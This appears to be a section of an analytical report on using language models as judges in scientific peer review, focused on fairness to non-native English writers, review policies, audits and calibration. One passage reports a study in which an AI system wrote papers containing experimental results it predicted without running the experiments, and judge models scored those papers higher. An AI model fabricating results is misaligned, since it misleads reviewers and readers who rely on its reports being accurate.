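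ICML 2026 tested two reviewing policies by randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to them. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to evaluate the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Because neither policy let a model judge the paper, this result applies only to limited help. The overall rates could also be similar because some authors gained while others lost.

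Such rules are hard to enforce. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy said they had used one in a way it forbade. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because reviewers who were also authors had broken the rules. A non-native author's reviews may therefore include a judge model's opinion even where the venue forbids it.

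### What an error costs

The same judge can be useful for one purpose and unsafe for another. The table compares four uses.

| Use | Cost of an error | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback before submission | Wasted work, or a fault left in the paper | The author |
| Help for a reviewer | An unfair criticism, or a missing one | The reviewer, the committee and sometimes the author |
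| Screening | A sound paper gets no full review | Often nobody |
| Ranking | Papers near the cutoff swap places | Often nobody |

Private feedback carries the least risk because the author knows the work and can ignore bad advice. It may especially help non-native writers, because if the model misreads a sentence, the author learns that the sentence is easy to misread and can fix it before anyone makes a decision about the paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues have released an open-source reviewing service for private feedback. An inexperienced author is less able to recognize bad advice, though, and may spend weeks on an experiment that the paper didn't need.

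When a model helps a reviewer, several people can correct its mistakes if they have time and the author can reply. AAAI reviews papers in two phases, and authors can respond only if their paper passes the first. Committee members at AAAI-26 could read the AI review when deciding which papers passed. If they rejected a paper at that point, its author had no chance to point out mistakes in the AI review.

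When a model judge screens papers, human reviewers will probably notice a weak paper that it passes, but they never see a sound paper that it rejects, so the venue never learns of that mistake. A judge used for screening should therefore have a low threshold for passing papers, and a person should read whatever it rejects.

A model judge ranks papers less reliably when wording changes the scores of some papers but not others, whereas inflating every score equally leaves the order unchanged. These errors are hard to see because each score looks reasonable by itself. An unaudited judge is therefore poorly suited to ranking closely matched candidates for grants or jobs.

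### Claims inside and outside one's own field

Whether researchers catch a model's error also depends on their background. If a model says that the protein CSK activates SRC, a biochemist will probably know that CSK inhibits SRC, but an astronomer probably won't.

Suppose a model judges 100 claims, half of them true, and accepts 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. It accepts 40 true claims and 15 false ones, so 27% of the accepted claims are false. A specialist who recognises and rejects ten of the false claims is left with 5 false claims out of 45, or 11%. For someone from another field who recognises none of them, the share stays at 27%. The same judge is much riskier for the second person, who also has more reason to use it.

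People working outside their field may also phrase the question badly, by leaving out a condition that every specialist takes for granted or using a term in its everyday sense. Non-native speakers may have difficulty with English as well. Asking the model for the passage that supports its verdict, and reading it, is a better check than asking the model how sure it is. If the passage is too technical to follow, the researcher needs to ask a specialist.

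Judge models are often inconsistent between languages, so repeating the question in the researcher's first language isn't a reliable check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* cites a study of 25 languages in which agreement beyond chance averaged only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. If the two verdicts differ, that is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show which one is right.

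### Polishing by language models

Many non-native writers seem to have their English polished by a model before anyone judges it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts published from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, vocabulary became markedly denser and more sophisticated while sentence structure became simpler. This change was larger in 2.47 million articles by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions than in 331,000 by authors with English names at American and British ones. Japanese and Korean authors showed a similar pattern, while German and French authors showed little or no consistent difference from the group with English names.

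To test whether language models could be the cause, Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020. Polishing changed the abstracts in the same direction, and other models had the same effect. The study can't show who used a model, and names are an imperfect guide to first language. But the timing, the pattern across languages and the experiment suggest that polishing with language models is widespread.

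Language models could greatly improve access to help with scientific English. A researcher who can't afford a professional editor can get help within minutes, or draft in their first language and translate. But polishing can also change the scientific claims. A model might drop a "may" or turn a result about 40 patients into a general claim, and a writer with limited English is less likely to notice. Authors can reduce this risk by comparing every number, negation and hedge with their draft.

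Lin and colleagues found that polishing also moved native and non-native abstracts in the same direction, towards a denser style, although differences between the groups remained. They warn that this style may take scientific writing further from the language the public reads. It may also make papers harder for readers with limited English, even though polishing helps non-native authors.

Access to tools is unequal too. Of the tools for which ICML reviewers stated a type of access, about a third were premium or institutional subscriptions and 7% were free versions. ICML also required reviewers to use tools that protect confidential text, which is easier for those whose institution pays for one. Authors' access probably varies in similar ways.

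Disclosure rules can burden non-native writers more than native ones. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose help with translation but only recommends disclosing edits for readability. The disclosure appears in the paper, so it may reveal to a reviewer or model judge that the author probably writes in a second language. Removing the disclosure before giving the paper to a model judge would solve this problem.

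#### Scores for model-written papers

Language models now largely write some papers, and judge models may favour these papers. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had a system built on two DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to ICLR. In the current version of the study, the model-written papers scored higher on average than the human ones on a ten-point scale, by 0.33 points with GPT-5.5 as judge, 0.17 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model-written papers reported experimental results that the system had predicted without running the experiments.

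Thirteen people with graduate-level training then compared 15 pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%. Li and colleagues had chosen the 15 pairs in which the judge favoured the model-written paper most, so people and the judge probably disagree less across all 100 pairs. The papers in each pair also described different research, so the model-written papers' higher scores may come from the ideas or the apparent results as well as the writing.

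Rewriting a paper with a language model can raise its score from a judge model even when the research stays the same, though this finding doesn't show that judges favour a non-native author's own research once a model has polished it. A venue that relies on such scores would put authors who can't or won't use these tools at a disadvantage.

### Auditing a judge with paired rewrites

A venue can test whether its judge treats wording fairly by giving it two versions of the same texts, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did with ICLR papers. The following example uses invented numbers.

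A journal wants a model to screen abstracts. It collects 400 old ones, half of which specialists consider sound enough for full review. It prepares two versions of each abstract, one in native English and one with errors typical of learners. People who know the fields find that the meaning has changed in 40 cases, and the journal drops those pairs. The model then screens the remaining 360 pairs, seeing one version at a time.

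| Abstracts | Passes both versions | Passes only the native | Passes only the non-native | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 sound | 130 | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| 180 unsound | 20 | 14 | 5 | 141 |

Among the sound abstracts, the judge passes 154 native versions (85.6%) and 138 non-native ones (76.7%), a gap of 8.9 percentage points. The decision differs between versions for 32 abstracts, and for 24 of these the judge passes only the native version. If wording made no difference, we would expect that number to be about 16, with a standard deviation of √32 / 2, or 2.8. The actual count is 2.8 standard deviations higher, and a count at least this far from 16 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

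The size of the gap is less certain. If b and c are the numbers of abstracts that pass in only one version, and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 24, c = 8 and n = 180, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the 95% range is roughly 3 to 15 points. For every 1,000 sound abstracts in this kind of English, the judge would reject about 90 more than it would if they were in native wording, but the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 150.

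The journal also runs the native versions a second time. Among the sound abstracts, 20 decisions change, 11 in one direction and 9 in the other. Much of the disagreement between the two wordings could therefore be random. But random changes nearly cancel out, so they can't easily explain a split of 24 to 8.

The judge passes 34 of the unsound abstracts in native wording and 25 in non-native wording, so it is stricter with non-native wording whether or not the work is sound. If it were mainly misreading the text, it would probably pass more of the unsound ones. Lowering the threshold for everyone would pass some sound abstracts that are now rejected, but also more weak ones. Having an editor read every rejection would be safer.

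Running the judge takes little effort, but checking 400 pairs for changes of meaning takes more than 33 hours at five minutes a pair. An audit also covers only the fields and kinds of English in the sample. If the 180 sound abstracts came equally from six fields, each field would have 30, and the margin of error for each would be about 15 points either way. The journal would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

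### Other safeguards

If an audit finds a problem, one possible fix is to have a model rewrite every text in a common plain style before the judge reads it. This should reduce how much fluency and expressions of confidence influence the verdicts. There seems to be no direct test of whether it makes verdicts fairer, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that some differences would remain. Rewriting could also change the claims, most often in texts that were already hard to understand, so authors should be able to check the version the judge will read.

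Giving a model judge references can help when it lacks relevant knowledge, but does little when it has misread the claim. New research has no answer key like the one in the perovskite study, so someone has to find the relevant papers, and a poor selection can make the judge's verdicts worse.

Calibration adjusts a judge's scores to match those of experts, and venues can do it separately for each field. Fichtl and colleagues show why it is necessary and where it fails. On 50 ICLR papers, human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8 and Llama 4 Scout gave 7.9. The best straight-line correction is

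corrected score = human average + r × (s_human / s_model) × (model's score − model's average)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores and each s is a standard deviation. For GPT-5, r was 0.62. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.25 for the papers' average human scores and 1.0 for GPT-5's. A paper that GPT-5 scored at 7.8 would therefore get about 5.1. For Llama 4 Scout, r was −0.01, so the correction would give almost every paper 4.3. Calibration can remove inflation but can't supply judgment that the model lacks.

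Calibration could also correct for some biases against particular topics. Li and colleagues paired papers about the risks and limitations of AI with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same human scores. Three judge models scored the papers on risks and limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Correcting such a gap requires expert scores for enough papers on each topic. These scores are expensive and contain the experts' own biases. The survey of multilingual judging found that researchers often check a judge only in English, where good human ratings are easiest to get. A venue could make a similar mistake by calibrating its judge on machine learning papers and then using it on history papers.

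Scoring language and substance separately takes almost no extra work, and it lets an editor send comments on language to the author while leaving them out of the decision. In the ICLR experiment, native wording mostly affected the judges' marks for clarity, though separate scores may not have been the reason. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed the separate scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6's instructions, the native and non-native versions each won for 14% of papers. Separate scores also did not keep confident wording from affecting the marks for substance.

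Using several judges reduces random error and exposes cases where models disagree. It can't remove shared preferences, such as the one for confident wording, and AI reviewers tend to raise the same points. Each additional judge also adds cost. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right, so a second model is most useful for flagging disagreements for a person to review.

A human expert in the subfield can catch mistakes that come from a model's limited knowledge of its methods, but this safeguard takes the most time. The scientists who worked with Kim, Yoon and colleagues spent almost ten minutes on each criticism, so checking an AI review with four criticisms would take about 40 minutes. Models can't yet do this checking reliably. On a test based on the scientists' ratings, the best of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, reached an F1 score of only 50.5%, though newer models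 may do better. Experts may also be biased against non-native wording, so expert checking is better at catching mistakes about methods than at preventing unfairness to non-native writers.

### Whether models are more even-handed than people

Model judges plausibly treat non-native writers more evenly than human reviewers do. None of the six judges in the ICLR experiment clearly preferred native wording. Human reviewers may well prefer it, though the experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues was too small to show this conclusively. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a study of the medical journal *Stroke*, in which submissions from countries where English is not the main language got lower scores and were less likely to be accepted, even after adjustment for other differences. Some of that gap could still reflect differences in the research.

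Human reviewers can also be biased about a paper's subject. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a language model to search reviews of language technology papers for bias related to the language studied. The model flagged 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.37% for papers on English. The bias was mostly negative. It concerns the language studied rather than the author's English, but it could affect many non-native English speakers, since researchers often study a language they speak.

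Models are also easier to audit. A model can review both versions of a paper afresh, which a person who has already read one of them can't do. If an audit finds a problem, the venue can change the prompt or the model and test again, which is much easier than retraining thousands of volunteer reviewers.

One reason not to use model judges with researchers from different backgrounds is that the ICLR experiment didn't include English with errors. Models can also judge a writer less favorably because of wording alone, as they did with the Japanese emails. Stated facts about a person can affect the models' judgments too, as other experiments with biographies and university names showed.

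When many venues use the same model as a judge, any unfairness also becomes more consistent. An author who meets one prejudiced reviewer may do better with the next, but a shared model could mark down the same author every time. Its reviews may look impartial because they are polite and well organised, which could make the unfairness harder to challenge.

For correct non-native English, the evidence modestly favours models over human reviewers. For English with frequent errors, there isn't enough evidence to prefer either. The human and model experiments used different texts and different degrees of non-native wording, so their results can't be compared directly. A fair comparison would give both kinds of reviewer the same papers, with each person reading only one version of any paper.
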